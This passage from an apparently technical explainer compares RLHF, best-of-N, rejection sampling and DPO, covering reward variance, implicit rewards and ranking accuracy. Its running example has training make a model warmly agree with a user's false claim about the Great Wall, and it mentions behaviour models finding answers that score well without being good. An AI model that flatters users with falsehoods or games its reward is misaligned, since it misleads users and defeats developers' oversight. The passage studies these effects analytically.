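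Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a narrow lead affects its output much more than it affects the trained model's. If A scored 0.51 instead of 1, just ahead of B, the user would still get A 76% of the time with best-of-N, but only 41% of the time with the trained model at β = 0.5.

Developers can also fine-tune the behaviour model on the answers that the preference model scores highest, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference fine-tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues compared their own method with a version of it and found that theirs made better use of the samples, because rejection sampling discards all but the highest-scoring answer.

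### Only answers the model already writes

The optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a very rare answer can stay rare even if it scores well. Suppose a fourth answer, D, corrects the user as warmly as A agrees with them. The preference model would give D a score of 3, but the reference model writes it only once in a million times. At β = 0.5, the optimum makes D about 400 times as likely before rescaling, but after rescaling D is still only one answer in 8,500. Training might not reach even that probability, because only about one in every 15,600 groups of 64 samples would include D.

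Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that an answer's influence on an update is proportional to its probability, even when the update takes every possible answer into account rather than a sample. Scores for very improbable answers therefore have little effect on training, whether they are right or wrong.

*DeepSeekMath* contains some early evidence that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent on questions a model can already sometimes solve. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. When the model answered each question several times, the majority answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. This was a small model in 2024, and the DeepSeek team suspected that their narrow choice of questions and basic sampling method were partly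 responsible for the lack of improvement.

In the iterative version of GRPO, the current behaviour model becomes the new reference model after each round, so repeated rounds can move the model further from the original reference. If the scores stayed the same, two rounds at β = 0.5 would have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.25. This can make a rare good answer more common, but it also weakens the restraint that keeps the model close to the original reference. In the Great Wall example, A would rise from 65% after the first round to 85% after the second.

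### One number for the whole answer

The preference model gives response A a single score, although A contains a friendly opening, a false claim and perhaps some neat formatting. In GRPO, every token of A gets the same advantage, so training makes both the friendly words and the false ones more likely.

Training on many samples can partly separate warmth from falsehood. If some warm answers were true and others false, and only warmth affected the score, true and false answers would have the same average advantage, and training would reinforce warmth alone. This can't happen in the Great Wall example, because the only warm answer the model writes is also the only false one.

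Long answers make the problem worse. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) analyses PPO when the only score comes at the end of the answer. Early in training, the value model predicts that score poorly, so variation in the score carries over into the advantages of individual tokens and makes the updates less stable.

More detailed scores can help the behaviour model learn. The DeepSeek team trained a model to score each step of a mathematical solution, which worked better for a 1.3-billion-parameter behaviour model than scoring only the whole solution. But Ahmadian and colleagues found no benefit in treating every token as a separate decision. The two results are compatible because scoring each step adds information about where a solution went wrong, while PPO's value model only spreads one final score over many tokens.

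### Differences within a prompt

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, but that level doesn't affect the behaviour model's training. If the preference model added 100 to every Great Wall score, the average would also rise by 100, so the advantages would stay the same. In the formula for the optimum, the addition would multiply both the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels out.

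The size of the score differences between answers to the same prompt does matter, which is more troubling because the largest differences need not be the most important. If 95% of labellers prefer neat formatting, the odds are 19 to 1. At β = 0.5 the optimum squares these odds, so the neat answer becomes 361 times as likely relative to the untidy one as it was before. If only 60% prefer the medical answer without the dangerous dose, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and that answer's relative likelihood rises by a factor of only 2.25. The same training run therefore nearly eliminates untidy formatting but leaves the dangerous answer fairly common.

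### When a more accurate preference model teaches worse

Developers usually judge preference models by ranking accuracy, which doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that relying on accuracy can lead developers to choose the wrong preference model. They focus on reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary among the answers a particular behaviour model is likely to give. The reward variance for the three Great Wall answers under the reference model is about 0.35.

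A preference model might rank the answers correctly, with true answers above false ones and polite above curt, but score them nearly equally, with B at 0.02, C at 0.01 and A at 0. At β = 0.5, even perfect training on these scores would raise the behaviour model's probability of giving B only from 40% to 41%. A second preference model scores B at 1, A at 0.1 and C at 0. It wrongly puts the false answer above the curt correction, but training on its scores would raise the probability of B to 82%.

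Razin and colleagues' first theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the expected score by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The bound holds for the preference model's own score and for any other measure of quality, including the true one. When likely answers have similar scores, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that it also can't grow quickly, so training remains slow.

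The second theorem states that, for any starting behaviour model, there is a preference model that ranks every pair correctly but from which the behaviour model improves arbitrarily slowly. There is also one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but from which the behaviour model improves quickly, because it scores one good answer far above the rest. The third theorem shows that the best preference model depends on the behaviour model. If a preference model's large score gaps all involve answers that a particular behaviour model almost never writes, that behaviour model learns very little from it.

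To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and trained it against several preference models. ArmoRM, an existing preference model, supplied the "true" scores in place of human judgement. Five of the preference models differed in how many of their training prompts had comparisons between the behaviour model's own answers. The researchers made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same scale because multiplying every score by 10 would otherwise multiply the variance by 100.

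| Preference model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the behaviour model's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Own answers for 50% of prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Own answers for 0% of prompts | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

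The compressed scores were perfectly accurate, but they improved the behaviour model much more slowly than less accurate preference models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even the uncompressed true scores improved it less than one of the learned preference models did. After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

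These correlations come from a handful of preference models, one of them built to be accurate and uninformative. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement. Accuracy also became more important as training went on. With learned preference models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the behaviour model found answers that scored well without being good. Behaviour models trained with accurate preference models usually reached a given level of true quality while moving less far from the reference model.

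A second experiment used four publicly available preference models and several behaviour models from the Pythia and Llama families. No single preference model was best for all the behaviour models. The preference model with the highest variance had the lowest score on the RewardBench test, 65.4. Training with it led to the largest increase in the scores it gave, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't lead to the largest increase in true quality.

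All the theorems make the simplifying assumption of exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, and the second and third also assume a model with a separate adjustable number for every answer. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and another preference model in place of people. The result also applies only to reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate preference model is always optimal.

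Razin and colleagues leave open how to increase reward variance. Multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in the gradient, and it didn't change the trends in their preliminary tests. They suggest training preference models to leave wider gaps between the scores of different answers. Other researchers change the prompts instead. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, under REINFORCE, the expected improvement on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance, which is a reason to sample high-variance prompts more often. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies the same principle to instructions whose answers no program can check. It adapts the prompts to the current behaviour model so that the model's answers earn different scores.

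No known measure reliably predicts, before training, which preference models will train a behaviour model well. In their 2026 follow-up, Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models separately against 13 preference models. They adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes in which the wrongly favoured answer scores below the behaviour model's average, since training rarely reinforces such answers. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

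## Training one model to do both jobs

The two-stage route turns comparisons into scores and then turns scores into probabilities. Because the second stage has an exact solution, developers can also work backwards from it to train the behaviour model directly on the comparisons, without learning scores first. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, known as DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning. In theory both routes produce the same behaviour model, but the two-stage route often gives better results in practice, and researchers disagree about why.

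### Solving for the score

The derivation starts from the optimum for a given set of scores:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Dividing both sides by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · ln [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · ln Z(x)

The first term is easy to calculate from the two models' token probabilities. The second is not, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could give. Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so β · ln Z(x) is the same in both scores and cancels out. Putting the difference into the preference model's loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

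−log σ( β · ln [ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · ln [ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

This is the loss that a preference model minimises, with the score replaced by the implicit reward, β · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. The implicit reward is positive for answers that the behaviour model gives more often than the reference model does, and negative for answers it gives less often.

At β = 0.5, the optimum for the Great Wall scores has these implicit rewards:

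| Answer | Score | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm, false) | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| B (polite, true) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| C (curt, true) | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −1.11 |

Every implicit reward is lower than the answer's score by β · ln Z(x) = 0.61, so the gaps between answers are the same.

DPO reaches these probabilities directly from the labels, without a preference model. If 62% of labellers choose A over B, the loss is smallest when the implicit reward of A is 0.5 above that of B. With β at 0.5, the odds of A to B must grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They were 0.75 to 1 under the reference model, so they become about 2 to 1. The two-stage route gives the same odds, 0.65 to 0.32. Ideal DPO therefore also produces a model that agrees with the false belief 65% of the time, because the labellers' preference for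 A is still in the data.

In principle, implicit rewards can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry preference model can. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that for any scores such a model could give, some language model has implicit rewards that differ from them only by a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

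### What a label does under DPO

Each comparison raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change is proportional to β and to 1 − σ, so the labels the model predicts worst have the most effect, as they do with a preference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's writing degenerate.

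Under DPO, a labeller's choice directly changes the weights of the model that users talk to. DPO needs only two models in memory, the behaviour model and a frozen reference model, while PPO can need four. The behaviour model doesn't have to generate answers during training, and developers can use comparisons that someone else collected years earlier on other models' answers.

The loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so very different behaviour models can fit the same labels about equally well. Suppose labellers compared A with B but never compared either with C. A behaviour model that gave A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70% would fit their labels about as well as the optimum does. A separate preference model trained on the same labels would have no direct evidence about C either. In the two-stage route, however, the behaviour model would generate C during training, receive some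 score for it and incur a KL penalty for making it so common.

Early results favoured DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had been trained on, with a win rate of 36% to PPO's 26%. Rafailov and colleagues got these results with little tuning of DPO's settings, but they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters.

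Some of DPO's lead probably came from PPO performing poorly. In one test, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true score for each continuation. DPO achieved higher scores at the same KL divergence even when PPO trained on the true scores. A faulty preference model can't explain that result, so PPO must have fallen well short of the optimum.

### Why the detour should gain nothing

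Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why a separate preference model is useful when, in theory, it shouldn't be. The preference model learns about people's choices only from the labels. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, no calculation on data can add information about the data's source. A preference model can therefore lose some of the information in the labels, but can't add to it. Letting the behaviour model write fresh answers doesn't add information about people's choices either, since no person judges those answers. If labellers preferred a false answer because they didn't check the facts, scoring it again with the preference model won't reveal the error.

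They also proved that the two routes give identical results in an ideal case. Suppose the preference model can represent exactly the same scores as the behaviour model's implicit reward. Training the preference model then selects the scores that make the labels most probable. These scores are the implicit reward of some behaviour model, M. Perfect reinforcement learning on them produces M, because the formula for the optimum reverses the formula for the implicit reward. DPO searches the same possible scores for the best fit to the same labels, so it finds M directly.

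The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover few of the possible answers. It requires perfect optimisation and a behaviour model flexible enough to express the optimum. It also assumes that the two models can express the same scores, which is somewhat plausible because developers often build both from the same network and change only the last layer.

### Two stages often win

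Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage training did better than DPO. Most such comparisons change several things at once, including the optimisation algorithm, so the team ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO as the optimiser in both routes.

For the single-stage route, they trained the model on the human comparisons in the usual way. For the two-stage route, they first trained a preference model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one extra layer. The behaviour model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the preference model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new labelled pair for DPO. Both routes used the same settings, including the number of training steps.

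With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage models had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the team trained on smaller fractions of the data. A further round of training with the preference model also improved a behaviour model that had already been through ordinary DPO on the same labels. A second pass of ordinary DPO achieved less, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The further round also improved the model on the mathematical training objective, so the gain wasn't limited to GPT-4o's judgements.

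Swamy and colleagues then examined five explanations, some by experiment and some only by argument.

A model may learn more from answers it is likely to write itself. One objection is that the labels on these answers come from a preference model trained on the old comparisons, and that one could in theory calculate the optimum without sampling any answers. Fresh answers therefore add no new information about people's preferences, but they could still help an imperfect optimiser.

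Another explanation is that DPO may not keep the behaviour model close to the reference model. Song and colleagues had proved that it can't do this unless the comparisons cover a wider range of answers. The unjudged answer C is an example of this failure. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close it in earlier work. They also used the same form of regularisation in both of their own routes.

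A third possibility is that extra examples make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of machine-labelled pairs by adding prompts from the fine-tuning data, but the win rate hardly changed.

Preference models might also benefit more from varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which all the summaries came from the fine-tuned starting model and GPT-4o picked the winners. A further round of two-stage training still improved a DPO-trained model, but two-stage training from the starting model only roughly matched DPO. They find this unsurprising, since the preference model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries. The similar results still suggest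 that some of the two-stage advantage in the main experiment came from training on the model's own summaries instead of other models'.

The last of the five explanations is that preference models handle unfamiliar answers better. The team found that they do in best-of-N tests, where separate preference models picked better summaries than implicit rewards did. But they were also better on familiar answers, and their advantage there correlated with their advantage in best-of-N. This leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and the same labels differ at all.

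### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is the generation–verification gap, meaning that for many problems, checking a solution is simpler than producing one. The same network could represent either skill, but networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. The preference model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries from the limited labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only for behaviour that is optimal under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search through all possible behaviour. In theory, DPO would do equally well under the same restriction, but the only known way to impose it is to train a preference model first.

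Writing an answer is harder than judging one, partly because a preference model sees the finished answer, whereas a behaviour model chooses each token before the rest exists and so has to learn how good the likely continuations are. Suppose that answers A and B both open with "Good question" and C opens with "No". Labellers never judged the opening itself. At the optimum, the opening's value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that might follow, weighted by their probability under the reference model. After "Good question", the reference model gives A three times in seven and B four times in seven, so the value is about 0.78 at β = 0.5. If it gave A only one time in ten, the value would be 0.58, although the scores of A and B would not change.

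The target for DPO thus combines the scores with the reference model's output probabilities. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, conclude that a behaviour model is more likely than a preference model of the same size to be too limited for its task. In the two-stage route, the behaviour model must also learn the values of openings, but it can learn them from as many scores as the developers have the computing power to produce, while DPO has to learn them from the labels.

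Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that judging really is simpler in their summarisation task. In best-of-N, a preference model much smaller than the behaviour model picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They also predicted that the two-stage advantage would vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways:

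- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. GPT-4o supplied the labels. A further two-stage round improved the DPO-trained model by only about one percentage point.
- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To predict this score, a preference model would in effect have to know the human summary, and could then simply write it out. Here the further round brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

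The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough labels, because the data would then determine the right behaviour directly. The gap stayed constant in their experiment, which doesn't support this prediction but is consistent with it if summarisation needs far more labels than anyone has collected.

Older results suggest that the advantage of learning to judge depends on the task. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared preference models with models that only imitated the better answer in each pair, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used both kinds to rank answers, scoring the imitators' answers by average log-probability per token. Preference models were far more accurate when answers varied by degree, as with summary quality, and their lead tended to grow with model size. There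 was little difference on yes-or-no questions, such as whether code passes its tests or an action is morally acceptable.

Askell and colleagues find this intuitive. When quality varies by degree, an imitation model must either train on only the very best answers, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. The comparison is only weak evidence about DPO, which also learns from rejected answers. The result for code is still a reason for caution. Checking a program is easy for someone who can run it, but a preference model only reads the text, so judging may be no easier for it than writing. The imitation models also had a strong start because they had already trained on a great deal of Python.

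### Sensitivity to exact wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards usually rank answers less accurately than separate preference models, but they reject the explanation that writing is harder than judging. An implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become, so it can be high for an answer that the model still almost never gives. Suppose that the reference model solves a problem one time in a billion. At β = 0.5, the implicit reward of correct solutions can exceed that of wrong ones by 1 even if the trained model finds a correct solution only about seven times in a billion. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that learning to recognise correct answers never requires more than a constant-factor increase in the probability of writing them.

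They tested the argument on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard. They trained two versions of Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, and the separate preference model ranked 98.0% correctly. The model that supplied the implicit reward could not write a single correct route, even for the networks in its training data.

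Razin and colleagues blame sensitivity to exact wording instead. They calculated how training on one comparison changes the score of some other answer, assuming for simplicity that the hidden states stay fixed. For a separate preference model, the change depends on how similar the answers' hidden states are, which largely reflect meaning. For an implicit reward, it also depends on which tokens the answers share. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to one, so making one wording more likely makes others less likely. If labellers prefer "The Wall can't be seen from the Moon", training on that label can lower the implicit reward of "It's invisible from up there", even though both are true and mean much the same.

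The effect was severe in a simple experiment whose prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, marked as chosen, and four that disagreed, marked as rejected. Both kinds of model learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate preference models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit rewards consistently ranked the paraphrases the wrong way round.

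That test used only eight responses, which makes it easy for a model to rely on particular words. The difference was smaller with realistic data. The team trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat comparisons, and separately on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical comparisons.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate preference model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
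| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Separate preference models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, and clearly better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. They ruled out some simpler causes of the overall difference. It persisted when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained separate preference models on the hidden states at every token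 instead of only the last.

The problem matters even if nobody uses a DPO-trained model as a judge. When an answer's implicit reward falls, the model becomes less likely to give that answer. A label favouring one true sentence could therefore make the model less likely to express the same truth in other words.

A separate preference model also did better than a DPO model in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested whether models could tell which answer suits the style a prompt calls for. Both were Tulu 3 versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The preference model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 55.4% correctly. When picking the best of four answers, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since it compares two finished models on machine-written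 answers.

None of these experiments settles why two-stage training produced better summaries. Razin and colleagues mainly tested how well models judge answers, and they accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain differences in what the trained models write. They prove that a model's implicit reward can recognise good answers even when the model cannot write them, but they do not prove that it can learn this from as few labels as a separate preference model needs.

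Swamy and colleagues' two special tasks fit either explanation. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so sensitivity to wording is no handicap, and two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase. A decisive test would train behaviour models by both methods on a task whose answers are much harder to write than to check but vary little in wording. Finding Hamiltonian cycles comes close, but Razin and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning on that task. Reinforcement learning might have failed too, because the preference model has nothing to reward if the behaviour model never writes a correct route.

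### When one of the models is too limited

The proof that both routes give the same result assumes that the behaviour model can represent the optimum. Shi and colleagues worked out what happens when it can't, or when the preference model can't represent the true scores. They assumed unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and measured success by the true score minus the KL penalty.

| Preference model can express the true scores | Behaviour model can express the optimum | Better route |
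|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same scores, otherwise either |

When the behaviour model is too limited but the preference model is not, the two-stage method uses the true scores to find the highest-scoring behaviour the model can produce. DPO instead fits the labellers' choices as closely as possible, which may not lead to that behaviour, and collecting new labels on the model's latest answers doesn't necessarily fix this. When only the preference model is too limited, the two-stage method passes its errors on to the behaviour model, while DPO avoids them.

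Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the source of true scores. When they limited the behaviour model by freezing the first half of its layers, two-stage training did better than DPO. DPO did better when they limited the preference model by training only its last block and output layer. It also did better when they limited both models, probably because the restricted preference model was especially weak.

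Developers seldom know which model is more limited. InstructGPT's preference model was almost 30 times smaller than its largest behaviour model, which suggests a risk that it couldn't express the right scores, but the behaviour model also had the harder task. Shi and colleagues also use their theory to interpret earlier experiments. For example, they attribute the early results in which DPO outperformed PPO to a weak preference model, although this can't explain the comparison in which PPO had the true scores.

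### How many comparisons each route needs

Some theory suggests that DPO needs more labelled comparisons than training a separate preference model does. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which the first token has d features, but only k of them affect the score. With n comparisons, a suitable method can reduce the preference model's error to roughly √(k · log d / n). DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n, because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference model would write next, which can make all d features matter. If d is 10,000, k is 10 and n is 100,000, the two expressions come to about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. They become equal at a little over a million comparisons, so the proven advantage of a separate preference model applies only when labels are scarce. In their GPT-2 experiments, which used between 1,000 and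 9,000 comparisons, separate preference models also did better when data were scarce.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion for simpler models, whose scores and log-probabilities are essentially weighted sums of fixed features. Leaving aside the effect of the KL penalty, the two-stage error shrinks in proportion to √(d_R/n) and DPO's in proportion to d_P/(βn), where n is the number of comparisons and d_R and d_P are the numbers of weights in the preference model and the behaviour model. DPO's error starts higher but falls faster as comparisons are added, and it grows with stronger optimisation (a smaller β). If both models have d weights, DPO's expression is smaller only when n is greater than d/β², which at β = 0.1 means more than 100 comparisons per weight. Real language models have billions of weights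 and rarely more than a few million comparisons, which would favour the two-stage route, though the number of weights is a crude measure of how much a neural network has to learn.

If no preference model of this simple kind can express the true scores, the limit Nika and colleagues proved on the two-stage method's error includes a fixed amount that more labels can't remove. DPO can avoid this fixed error if developers reduce β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons they collect.

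## Whether the behaviour model holds the preferences it was trained on

People often say that RLHF gives a language model human preferences. Applied to the behaviour model, this could mean several things:

- It acts as the preference model favours, giving high-scoring answers more often than it did before training.
- It ranks answers as the preference model does, giving the better-scoring answer in a pair the higher probability.
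- It aims at the score, which means that it represents what will score well and answers as it does for that reason.

Even in the Great Wall example, one of these claims can be true while another is false. With a strong KL penalty, β = 2, the optimal model gives A (warm, false) 40% of the time, B (polite, true) 41% and C (curt, true) 19%. The average score rises from 0.35 to 0.51, so the model acts more as the preference model favours. But it still gives B a higher probability than A, although A has the higher score. We also can't tell from the probabilities whether the model agrees with users out of habit or because it has worked out that agreement scores well.

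### Acting

Developers can easily test how a model acts by having it write answers before and after training, then comparing the average scores or asking people which answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning directly optimises the average score, so a successful run almost guarantees that this score rises.

DPO offers less assurance because its loss can improve while the model shifts to answers outside the dataset, as in the earlier case where labellers never judged C. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited comparisons of the reference model's own answers, and even if people like the new answer far less. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a behaviour model in which one adjustable number controls the probabilities of three answers. DPO put the answers in the wrong order and lowered the average true score,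 but it raised that score when the data contained ten comparisons of each pair. The outcome depended on how often each pair was compared, as well as on what people preferred.

### Ranking and the ideal odds

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested ranking in publicly available models that developers had trained with RLHF or DPO. They counted a pair as correct if the model gave the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the models scored below 60% on common comparison sets. (In one of the sets, UltraFeedback, only a perfect ordering of four answers counted, which guessing would achieve about 4% of the time.)

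This test differs from that of Razin and colleagues, who used implicit rewards, which measure how much more likely an answer has become. At β = 2, A has gained more than B but is still less likely, so ranking the pair by implicit reward agrees with the preference model, while ranking it by probability does not. Chen and colleagues chose probability because it determines what the model writes.

They also worked out how a perfectly trained model would rank each pair. If a share α of labellers prefer the chosen answer, the ideal odds are

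π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) = [ π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ] · [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

The Great Wall optimum is one instance of this formula, which applies to both ideal reinforcement learning and ideal DPO if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

The formula shows that even perfect training may leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model favours the less preferred response strongly enough. The reference model's odds of A to B are 0.75 to 1, and 62% of labellers prefer A, so the ideal model ranks A above B only if β is below about 1.74.

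Chen and colleagues compared real models with this ideal on AlpacaFarm, a set of comparisons with several labels per pair. The ideal depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

| Behaviour model | Accuracy | Ideal accuracy | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
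| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The ideal figures are probably somewhat too high. When all the labellers of a pair agreed, the formula gave infinite odds, so the researchers replaced α = 1 with a number just below 1. But a few labellers can easily agree on a pair that would divide a larger group. Still, any overestimate is unlikely to explain gaps of up to 59 percentage points.

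### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model makes the rejected answer than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues proved that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(βc)

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, because the behaviour model and the reference model start out identical. For A over B at β = 0.5, c is 0.29 and the loss only has to fall to 0.62 before the order changes. Real answers are much longer, so c can be much larger. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, and the reference model makes each token in the chosen answer 10% less likely than the corresponding token in the rejected one. The rejected answer is then e²¹ times as likely as the chosen one, which is more than a billion times. At β = 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall to 0.12 before the behaviour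 model makes the chosen answer the more likely of the two.

DPO gives a badly misranked pair no stronger push than a correctly ranked one, because the strength of the push depends on the gap in implicit reward, which starts at zero for every pair. The push also weakens as the gap grows. In the 200-token example, it has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.11 just before the order changes. Meanwhile, the average loss can keep falling because the gap is widening on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

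Chen and colleagues observed this when they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs by the time the loss on unseen comparisons was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

This analysis doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the explanation may be simpler. Reinforcement learning directly adjusts only the probabilities of answers the behaviour model writes itself, and the answers in a comparison set often come from other models.

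### What a low ranking accuracy means

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less likely. Labellers often choose the longer answer, which helps to explain how the models in the table could do worse than guessing. Adjusting for length raises their accuracy to slightly above 50%. But Chen and colleagues point out that the adjusted figure may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how to generate text from length-adjusted probabilities.

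The probability of a response also depends on how many ways there are to word it. Suppose a model politely corrects the user 40% of the time, using 1,000 equally likely wordings, and warmly agrees 30% of the time, using ten equally likely wordings. Each correction then has a probability of 0.0004 and each agreement 0.03. The model corrects the user more often than it agrees, but it ranks each agreement above each correction. A low ranking accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model gives bad answers. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

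In their experiments, Pythia's ranking accuracy and the win rate of its responses, as judged by GPT-4, rose together early in DPO training. Once the model had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

Later papers have mostly built on the finding instead of repeating the measurements. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists DPO's difficulty in correcting rankings as a known limitation, and *FocalPO* (2025) responds by concentrating training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Replications on newer models are hard to find, so the percentages are best read as describing small models from 2023 and 2024.

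A model may not have a single consistent ranking of answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) studied models that label their own training data. The models' implicit rewards often conflicted with the judgements they wrote when asked to compare the same two answers, and the rate of conflict stayed high over successive rounds of training.

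### The argument that reward is not the target

A model could act and rank exactly as the preference model does without aiming at high scores. In 2022 Alex Turner argued, under the title "Reward is not the optimization target", that researchers were wrong to assume such an aim. His argument concerned policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The score determines the size and direction of a change to the network's weights. The update rule doesn't present the score to the network as a goal.
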